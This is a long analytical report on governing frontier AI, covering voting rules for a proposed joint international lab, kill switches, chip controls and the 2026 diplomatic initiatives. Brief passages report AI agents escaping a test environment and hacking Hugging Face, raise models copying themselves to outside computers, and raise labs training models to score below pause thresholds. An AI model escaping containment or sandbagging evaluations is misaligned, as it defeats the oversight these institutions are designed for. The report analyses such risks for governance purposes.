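A Chinese refusal to join would be less immediately fatal to an agreement, because China has less computing power, but members would be reluctant to pause for long while China stayed out. The usual penalty for holdouts is to deny them advanced chips, but the United States already restricts China's access to those, so the threat would add little. Members could offer to relax the restrictions, but that would give China the computing power to catch up if it later broke the agreement.

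## Voting rules

A government that joins a joint lab accepts limits on what it may do at home in exchange for a vote. The value of that vote depends on both its size and the rules for counting votes. Forethought's plan bases votes on equity and gives the United States 52%. Depending on details the plan leaves open, New Zealand might be able to block a model's release, or the United States might be able to release it over everyone else's objections.

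### Votes and power

The simplest rule is one state, one vote, which gives Luxembourg the same vote as Germany. Weighted voting gives more votes to members that pay more, use more of the service or have more people. Powerful countries tend to prefer it. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because developing countries rejected weighted voting. The paper is an informal review that draws partly on conversations with language models.

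A voting system needs a threshold, the share of votes required to pass a decision. A simple majority is more than half the votes, and a supermajority is a larger share, such as two-thirds. A member that can stop a decision alone has a veto, and under a rule of unanimity every member has one. A blocking minority is a group with enough votes to stop a decision. Where two-thirds must agree, that is any group with more than a third of the votes.

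The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whom Forethought cites, describe the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off. A high threshold makes agreement slow and difficult, while a low one lets the majority impose decisions that hurt the countries it outvotes.

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure. A member is critical to a group that could pass a decision if the group could not pass it without that member. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

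If members A and B each have 49% of the votes and C has 2%, any two of them can pass a decision under a simple majority, but none can alone. All three therefore have the same power, although A has almost 25 times as many votes as C. If the threshold rises to two-thirds, decisions need the votes of both A and B, and C's vote never matters.

| Member | Votes | Power under a simple majority | Power under a two-thirds rule |
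|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 49% | 33% | 50% |
| C | 2% | 33% | 0% |

If A instead had 52%, it would have all the power under a simple majority, since it could win alone and no group could win without it. The index treats every possible group as equally likely, but real governments have allies and rivals, so a country with a high score may seldom cast the deciding vote.

### How existing organisations vote

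CERN gives each member state one vote, even though contributions depend mainly on national income. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), most decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, and the budget needs two-thirds of them. Starting a new research programme or appointing the director-general needs two-thirds of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote.

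Equal voting works at CERN partly because losing a vote does a country little harm. A country that dislikes a new programme can usually stay out of it, and then it neither pays for the programme nor votes on how it is run. Members of a frontier AI lab couldn't avoid the consequences of a decision by staying out, because a dangerous model could harm a country that had voted against releasing it.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes mainly by quota, the sum each member contributes based on the size of its economy. Loans need a simple majority, but major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has 16.49%, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. It can't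 approve a loan alone, but it can block any change to the quotas or the IMF's founding articles. Those changes need 85%, and the other members together have 83.51%. Ethiopia and the 16 other African countries that share its seat on the executive board have 1.40% between them.

The veto can delay even decisions that the American government supports. In December 2023 governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in IMF quotas, a total they could only have reached with American votes (IMF, 2023). Members then had to consent to the increase, which in the United States required going to Congress. In April 2026 the IMF was still waiting (Reuters, *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower*, 2026). The reform would not have reduced American influence, since it left voting shares unchanged (Bretton Woods Committee, *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*).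 A joint lab that asked its members for more money before every large training run could expect similar delays.

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members with one vote each. Important decisions need nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a member is critical, meaning that a resolution would fail if that member switched its vote to no. Each permanent member is critical in all 848 groups that could pass a resolution, while each of the ten elected members is critical in only 84. A permanent member's index is therefore about 16.7% and an elected member's about 1.7%.

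The European Union uses a double majority for most of its laws. A proposal passes if 55% of the governments, currently 15 of 27, support it and their countries have at least 65% of the EU's population. The share of governments rises to 72% for some proposals that don't come from the European Commission. Small countries benefit from the count of governments and large ones from the count of people. Thirteen governments can block an ordinary proposal, and so can four whose countries have more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half the EU's people but still need a fourth government to block. The EU still requires unanimity on tax and security.

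### Intelsat's thresholds

Intelsat weighted its members' votes but also had a rule that required the United States to find some allied support. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) assigned each member a quota, which set both its share of the costs and its number of votes. The United States had 61.0, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. Twelve other European members shared the remaining 9.9, with Italy's 2.2 the largest quota among them.

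Most questions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone if the members failed to agree. On fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts, launches, charges and the type of satellite, supporters needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5:

61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5

The other members had only 39 votes between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed European support, because it needed 12.5 votes from other members, and Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 together. France and West Germany fell just short with 12.2, but Britain and either one of them had enough.

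The extra requirement dropped from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for several of the fourteen subjects if the members hadn't agreed after sixty days. These subjects included the type of satellite for the global system, and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so a united Europe could delay the first global system by two months but not stop it. The 12.5 rule had no time limit on other subjects, such as charges and the terms for new members. Europe couldn't prevent a quorum by boycotting meetings, because a quorum also required only the largest member's votes plus 8.5.

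New members reduced everyone else's quota in proportion, and the newcomers' combined share could not exceed 17%. The American minimum was therefore:

61.0% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%

Forethought gives the United States a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent, since a starting share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%. The 61.0% in the treaty annex is the better starting figure. The difference matters because the United States would have lost control of ordinary decisions if its share had fallen below half.

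Newcomers also weakened the Europeans. If the newcomers had taken their full 17%, they could have given the United States the 12.5 votes it needed without support from any original member. Poorer countries that wanted cheap telephone links might have been easier to persuade than Britain or France.

Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous. The thresholds could still affect those decisions, because members bargain based on what will happen if talks fail. A European government that knew it could delay a contract for only sixty days had a reason to settle early.

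The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took away the American veto when it came into force in 1973. Votes on the board of governors broadly followed each member's use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. Any excess went equally to the other governors.

Intelsat's board could approve an important decision with the support of either four or more governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block a two-thirds majority by itself as long as it had 40% of the votes, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to block approval by all but three. Intelsat also had an assembly in which each state had one vote, but the assembly had limited power over the satellite business.

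### Testing "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's proposal follows Intelsat in giving allies influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority, including choosing the company that builds the models, limiting what values a model may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

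Forethought doesn't specify what the two-thirds is a share of. Only countries would vote, but companies and individuals could buy some of the 23% of equity reserved for later investors. It's also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with the 10% of equity they would get. Forethought mentions that 10% when it describes how votes would be distributed, but doesn't list voting among these countries' benefits.

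If a decision needs two-thirds of all voting shares but only the nine founders vote, they have 52% + 15% = 67%, barely above the 66.7% required. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% evenly, each has 1.875%, and losing any one of them would lower the total to about 65.1%, so every founder would have a veto. But if shares followed the size of each economy, New Zealand's would be roughly 0.2%, and the others could reach two-thirds without it.

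Now suppose that companies buy the entire 23% and that the count leaves out shares without votes. Countries in good standing vote with their 10%. The total is then 77%, and the American share is:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States could make every major decision alone once outsiders without votes had bought 22 of the 23 points, because it would then hold 52 of the 78 points counted, exactly the two-thirds required. If the count included only the founders' shares, as it might before anyone else had invested, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%, from the first day.

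Other countries might buy the 23% instead. If countries in good standing could vote too, all the equity would then carry votes, and the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from other members. The smaller founders together have 15 points, but one large country that joined later might have as many. If China bought 15%, it and the United States could pass a major decision even if all eight other founders objected.

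Forethought includes a second condition in its summary of the plan, which is that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this out. The difference is large:

| Which votes count | Under the draft treaty | If six of nine founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| All equity counts, but only founders vote | All nine founders must agree | All nine founders must agree |
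| Companies buy the 23%, and their shares don't count | The United States decides alone | The United States needs any five other founders |
| Only the founders' shares count | The United States decides alone | The United States needs any five other founders |
| Countries buy the 23%, and all shares have votes | The United States needs 14.7 more points from any country | The United States needs 14.7 more points and five other founders |

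The founders' count makes no difference where all nine must agree. Where the United States could otherwise act alone, the count lowers its Banzhaf index from 100% to about 25% and raises each ally's from zero to about 9%. The calculation is the same as for the Security Council. The United States is critical in all 93 groups of founders that contain it and at least five others, and each ally is critical in 35 of them. Together, the eight allies have 75% of the voting power by this measure and 15% of the equity.

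These figures overstate the allies' bargaining strength, because all eight depend on the United States for defence. The rule would still protect them, because any four founders could block a major decision, no matter who bought the remaining shares. The four chip-supply countries are the most obvious group to form such a block.

Forethought clearly doesn't intend the readings that let the United States decide alone, because it says its voting rules meaningfully limit the United States on the most important decisions. The missing condition is probably an oversight, but it would be a serious one in a real treaty. Amendments are also major decisions, so a country with two-thirds of the votes could rewrite the rest of the agreement, including the rule that defined its powers. The draft treaty also leaves out the kill switches and split encryption keys in the main proposal.

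Intelsat's formula avoids part of the problem because a threshold of "the largest member's votes plus 12.5" doesn't depend on how many voteless shares exist. If only the founders could vote and the eight allies had equal votes, the United States would need seven of them, since six would bring only 11.25 points. After sixty days, when the requirement falls to 8.5 points, it would need five allies, making six of the nine founders, as in Forethought's summary. The formula would still need a limit on later members. Otherwise, the United States could get its extra votes from one big investor, as it might have got them from Intelsat's newcomers.

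### Which decisions go to a vote

Even with the six-of-nine rule, the allies' influence depends on which decisions the treaty treats as major. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include starting or pausing a training run. Members would agree by a two-thirds vote on a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions a developer must take as its models become more capable. Within that policy, the United States could decide alone when to build the next model. It could apparently also change the compute threshold, since the draft leaves that to the project without calling it a major decision.

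Deployment is on the list, but the draft doesn't define it. If it means only selling a model to customers, the United States could use an unreleased model inside the project to speed up AI research without the allies' consent. That may be the most important use if an intelligence explosion is possible. A safer treaty would count internal use for AI research as deployment and require the same majority for it.

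Adding more decisions to the list would weaken Forethought's main argument for the plan, which is that letting the United States run most things makes it more attractive to Washington and less bureaucratic. A project whose members voted on every experiment would move slowly and might fall behind its competitors. The ITER fusion project shows how cautious governments can be. It weights votes by contribution, but its members must be unanimous on the budget, cost sharing, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. ITER's partners can accept delays because no rival is close to selling fusion plants. According to a survey of people who work at international organisations, summarised by Forethought, consensus rules make an organisation seem worse at solving problems.

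The strictest voting rules in existing organisations usually cover money, security and changes to the founding treaty. A frontier lab could follow the same pattern by keeping a simple majority for hiring, research topics and routine purchases, and requiring two-thirds of the votes plus the support of six founders for internal deployment, public release and the model's basic values. Publishing a model's weights should require something closer to unanimity, because it cannot be reversed. Selling access through an API is easier to undo, so it can have a lower threshold.

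### Deadlock

When members can't agree, the existing state of affairs continues, and whether that is safe depends on the decision. Assuming that the United States doesn't have two-thirds by itself, deadlock under Forethought's draft treaty would have these effects:

| Decision | Majority needed | If the members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start or pause a training run | More than half | The United States decides |
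| Deploy a model or publish its weights | Two-thirds | The project keeps the model to itself |
| Amend the treaty | Two-thirds | The old terms remain |
| Punish a country that breaks the rules | Two-thirds | Nobody punishes it |

A deadlock over deployment is fairly safe, at least if internal use also needs a vote. Deadlock is more dangerous when members are voting on punishment, because the country under investigation can carry on while the others argue. One remedy is to make withdrawing a model easier than releasing it, for example by requiring two-thirds of the votes for release but only one-third for withdrawal. This rule would work well in the first weeks after a release but less well later, when hospitals and companies relied on the model and a few governments could threaten to switch it off during a trade dispute.

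Disputes over money have a simpler solution. Intelsat's members had to pay their quotas of the first $200 million, but contributions beyond that were optional. If a member declined to pay, others could cover its share, and quotas and votes changed to match. A parliament could reduce its country's influence by refusing to pay more, but it couldn't stop the programme. This would suit an AI project that raised money in stages, though the richest member could gain votes each time the others declined to pay. That member would most likely be the United States, so the treaty would need a cap on votes like Intelsat's 40%.

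Negotiating permanent terms is another likely source of deadlock. Intelsat's interim agreement called for permanent terms by January 1970 but stayed in effect until they were ready in February 1973, so the country that benefited most from the interim terms lost nothing by delaying. Forethought's draft sets a deadline for permanent terms but no penalty for missing it. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its majority indefinitely. The treaty could instead cut the American share of the votes to 40% on the deadline unless the members agreed otherwise. The United States would then need at least one other country's support for ordinary decisions and would have a reason to negotiate, but it might refuse to sign a treaty with this provision.

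### Emergencies

Some decisions can't wait for a vote. Under the rules that CERN (2023) adopted for its council, the president or any five member states can call an extraordinary session. Delegates normally get ten days' notice, which the president can waive in cases of extreme urgency, but a majority of the member states must still be present. This procedure would be quick enough to discuss a delayed research programme, but a model might copy itself to outside computers within hours, possibly before the council could meet.

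Forethought's plan would give each founder a kill switch to shut down the data centres without waiting for a vote, but it has no procedure for restarting them. If the United States could order a restart by simple majority, an ally's shutdown might be brief. If a restart needed every founder's consent, one government could keep the project shut down until its demands were met.

A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. Any founder could stop the computers for three days, for example, while technical staff from all nine countries examined the problem. Extending the stop would take four founders, the same number that could block a major decision under the six-of-nine rule. A government that repeatedly stopped the computers without good evidence might lose the right to do so alone for a year. Data centre operators would need their own authority to shut down at once, since they would probably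 notice a fault before any head of government.

These rules would work best against accidents, when most members want the same thing. They would do less to restrain a host government prepared to disable the switches.

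## Bodies that decide on frontier development without building models

Companies could keep building frontier models while an international body set limits and checked that everyone respected them. Such a body would cost governments far less than a joint lab, and its members wouldn't have to agree on who owned a model. But it would need companies and governments it doesn't control to obey its decisions. There are three main designs:

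| | International AI Agency | Convention on the intelligence explosion | Institution in the September 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Belfield, 2024 | Forethought, 2026 | 20 governments and the European Commission |
| Trigger | None, since it works all the time, mainly on training runs above about 10^26 FLOP | Experts decide that an intelligence explosion is beginning | Capability thresholds that nobody has defined yet |
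| Who sits on it | Probably the United States and its allies | The United States and countries that pause their own development | Presumably any UN member state |
| What it can order | Nothing directly, but members refuse chips to countries that fail its standards | Nothing, but the United States would have promised to pause, and delegates would draft treaties | Nothing beyond calling states together |
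| How it learns of violations | Company reports, remote checks on chips, data centre audits | Unspecified checks that other countries have paused | Shared incident reports and unspecified verification |

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use the technology peacefully. Belfield's proposed agency would do the same three jobs for AI: harmonise national rules, check that members follow them, and help poorer countries with skills and computing power. This help would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

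The agency would grow in five phases out of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up to test models. The institutes would first test the newest models, then share data and divide up the research. Regular AI summits would turn their common practices into standards. The agency would then monitor companies, first by comparing their published policies with the rules and with independent test results, and later by checking chips remotely. In the last phase, inspectors would enter only the largest data centres. They might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering, which would reveal little about a company's methods.

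The last phase could take a long time. The IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to settle on a model inspection agreement. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much confidential information to protect.

Belfield proposes enforcing the agency's standards through a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that complied with the standards. A country that broke the rules couldn't rely on its existing chips for long, because they go out of date within a few years.

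Members would need to know where the chips were. Belfield would start with a registry based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last registered holder would be responsible. Chips could also confirm their location by answering a coded message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 100 kilometres away can reply in about 1 millisecond, but one 8,000 kilometres away needs at least 80. A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away, but not nearer. A stricter version would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit.

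Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-China rivalry, existing chip controls and fear of espionage. He also acknowledges that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows only some countries to have the best chips.

Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but not about AI, and that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield answers that tests will provide evidence of the danger and that frontier training needs enormous, visible data centres. The second answer has weakened. He wrote in 2024 that large improvements in algorithms would undermine his plans, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold for the oversight he proposes.

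A lighter version of the idea, the International AI Organisation that Belfield attributes to Trager and others, would certify each country's regulation instead of monitoring companies. It would be easier to accept but would depend on the honesty of national regulators. The strictest version, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), is a treaty that would ban large training runs, restrict research and create a body to enforce both. Scher acknowledges that it would be hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

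### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

Forethought proposes a body that would meet once, just as AI began to speed up its own development. A panel of leading experts would decide when that point had come, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. The meeting should happen before any country is far more powerful than the others, but late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to help them with the drafting.

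The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for a month once the panel had decided. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal model weights. Forethought mainly has European countries and China in mind. Delegates could give their views, but the United States would probably still make the decisions.

The agenda would go well beyond AI. Delegates would draft treaties on new weapons of mass destruction, on the use of space and the oceans for energy, on the rights of digital beings, and on protecting democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people.

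Forethought argues that politicians act more readily on a single event than on a gradual change, and that a one-month pause is short enough to be feasible. Delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time. Scientists might help bring the pause about by agreeing to stop their research if the United States broke its promise.

One objection is that the leading country has little reason to stop. Forethought replies that pausing would make theft, supply disruption and pre-emptive attack less likely, and that leaders would be uneasy about a technology that could undermine their own position. The United States might also soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. Forethought suggests that the treaties could require further development to take place in an international project, but it also relies partly on the United States choosing to comply. It concedes in its summary of the proposal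 that enforcement might not work.

### The call of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development.

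On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

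Twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The text has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Reports give different counts. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders, while Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counted 20 countries and the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission, probably counting Finland twice.

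The signatories are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. No signatory is home to a company that trains the strongest models.

As Hindustan Times points out, the call isn't binding, doesn't define the thresholds and doesn't create an agency. Its supporters would still have to negotiate all of that. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to work for a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027.

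### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days after the call. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

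Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and didn't want to "open it up". Forethought's convention depends on an American promise to pause, so it has no chance while Trump holds this position. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

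The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, Beijing would need to know quickly that it wasn't an attack. But the two governments would first have to learn about such incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both would need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The September announcements didn't settle who would staff the channel or what counted as an incident.

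US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the summit, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

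### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants from governments, companies, research and civil society, some by video. The resulting *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had signed the September call. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not on the list. Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing.

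The companies' signatures are the main advance on September. Developers promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in shutdown mechanisms, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. All signatories agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. This would advance the second and third phases of Belfield's plan.

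Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries without such standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

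Voluntary arrangements can also lose political support. The G7 countries updated their reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2026, but their leaders' summit texts did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The United Nations and Shanghai

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, neither of which is a regulator. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. On 21 September 2026, the day of the joint call, it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, met in July 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027. According to a UN transcript, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree between the sessions on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.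 Governments would need that groundwork before any institution could compare one country's tests with another's.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

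The fullest account of the WAICO text is Anna Sytnik's column *Интеллектуальное большинство* in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. By August China counted 38 founders, none from the G7 or the EU. WAICO covers only civilian AI. It has a council, in which each country has one vote, and a secretariat, but no permanent independent body of scientists. Members would settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Sytnik expects WAICO to coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects, which would give poorer countries a reason to join, but it has no means to stop a dangerous training run.

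The agreement takes effect after three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026), so WAICO could begin with three members, two of which could outvote the third. China was the first to ratify, in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement took effect. Russia's decree took effect the same day, so the outlet may have confused the decree with the agreement.

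### What is binding

WAICO's agreement is the only treaty among these texts, and it binds only countries that ratify it. The September call and the Paris declaration are political promises. The UN panel can only advise, and the US–China channel, once it exists, would let the two governments warn each other without obliging either to stop anything.

National governments have the real power, as the US export order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. An international standard would matter most if national regulators wrote it into their own rules. The Paris promises could become binding this way, but only in countries that adopted them.

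### Who measures a threshold

Compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on it. Capability is closer to what governments care about, but someone has to test for it. Forethought's panel would need access to companies' unreleased models, and the proposal doesn't explain how the panel would get it or who would appoint the members.

The panel would also be under great pressure. If it announced a threshold too early, companies would lose a month's work and governments would be less likely to believe the next warning, but if it waited, the announcement might come too late. A reader of Forethought's proposal raised the possibility that no intelligence explosion comes, and that governments wait for one while the dangers of gradual progress build up. The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of such a danger, since it was serious but not a sign that an intelligence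 explosion had begun.

One remedy would be to publish several measures and their limits in advance and make the pause automatic when, say, three of five measures crossed their limits. The panel could cancel the pause by a large majority, but its members wouldn't need the courage to start one. Companies might train their models to score below the limits, so some measures would have to be hard to fake, such as how much of a company's research AI carries out.

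A serious incident could be a second trigger. Governments may find it easier to agree that an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers than that it has reached a certain level of ability, but this trigger would take effect only after harm had occurred.

### Whether a month is enough

Governments rarely reach important agreements within a month. The conference that finished the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had drafted much of the text beforehand. WAICO, which requires little of its members, took about a year from proposal to signature. Two months after Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel in September, they had announced no breakthrough.

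Forethought answers that planning a convention would encourage governments to do most of the work beforehand, as drafters of constitutions often do. This is persuasive for topics such as new weapons, where diplomats can prepare a text now. It is less persuasive for issues nobody has thought of yet, which are one of Forethought's reasons for holding the convention late.

The convention also needs something like Belfield's agency in place before it meets. Delegates may attend only if their countries have verifiably paused, but outsiders can't tell what a data centre is computing. Inspectors, chip registries and remote checks would therefore have to be working before the threshold was crossed.

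The United States could bear the direct cost of a one-month pause. OpenAI's planned $50 billion of spending on compute this year comes to about $4.2 billion a month, and the company could use much of that capacity to serve customers during a pause. If the American lead really is a year, a rival that kept working would reduce it to eleven months. But if AI is already speeding up research, a rival with similar models and ten times today's pace of progress would gain the equivalent of ten months at today's pace. Forethought expects the leader to be more than a month ahead and accepts that the plan might fail if it isn't.

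### Enforcement without the United States and China

The countries behind the September call could still act on their own by refusing to let companies sell a model that hadn't passed an agreed test. The EU's market is large enough for most developers to take notice, and companies would prefer one set of tests to twenty. But a sales ban doesn't affect a model that a company uses only in its own research, and American or Chinese developers could release their best models elsewhere first. Hospitals and businesses in the signatory countries would then have to wait for those models, and they would be the first to complain.

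Withholding chips would be more effective, but the signatories don't control enough of the supply chain. Belfield's chip agreement needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and of these only the Netherlands signed the call. If the United States joined and China didn't, the agency could bind most frontier developers, but not the Chinese ones. Without the United States, it would cover neither the leading companies nor the leading chip designers.

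Competing blocs make a compromise harder. According to Sytnik, the United States has drafted a warning that countries joining China's system could lose their place in Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. Kazakhstan belongs to both and also signed the September call. If the United States carried out the threat, countries like Kazakhstan would have to choose between the two, and an institution that needs both superpowers would lose some of the members best placed to mediate between them.

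## Legitimacy and public participation

Under Forethought's plan, nine governments would write the rules, and more than 180 other countries would be expected to stay out of frontier training. Many would comply because they need chips, but whether they ought to comply depends on what gives the nine governments a right to decide.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses in which political theorists use the word "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. An AI project could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. People might trust a badly run project because it produced effective medicines, or distrust a careful one because it was American.

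Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites a KPMG survey of 42 countries in which 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. This shows strong demand for rules, but not whom people would trust to write them.

### By the people or for the people

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, derives two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Under input legitimacy ("by the people"), decisions deserve obedience because they express what the governed want. Under output legitimacy ("for the people"), they deserve it because they solve problems that people couldn't solve alone.

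Requiring everyone's consent gives an institution excellent input legitimacy, but it may rule out any effective solution when interests conflict. Majority rule gets more done, but Scharpf argues that it works only where people share a sense of belonging together, so that the outvoted can trust the majority to consider their welfare. Citizens of one country often have that trust, but American and Chinese members of a world AI board probably wouldn't.

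One of Scharpf's examples from economic integration carries over well to AI. The German central bank could set interest rates that raised unemployment in France, where no voter had any say over the bank. A frontier model can also harm people abroad who have no say over it, and on a larger scale. If the US government let a dangerous model onto the market and criminals used it to attack a Kenyan hospital, Americans could vote that government out, but the hospital's patients could not.

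*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added a third category of legitimacy, "throughput", which covers how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation an institution's internal processes are. Secrecy makes this the hardest kind of legitimacy for a frontier lab to achieve.

### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, reject three simple tests of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but a weak democratic state may join only because staying out would be ruinous, and voters' influence weakens with each step between their elected representatives and international officials. Full global democracy would need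 a worldwide political community, which doesn't exist.

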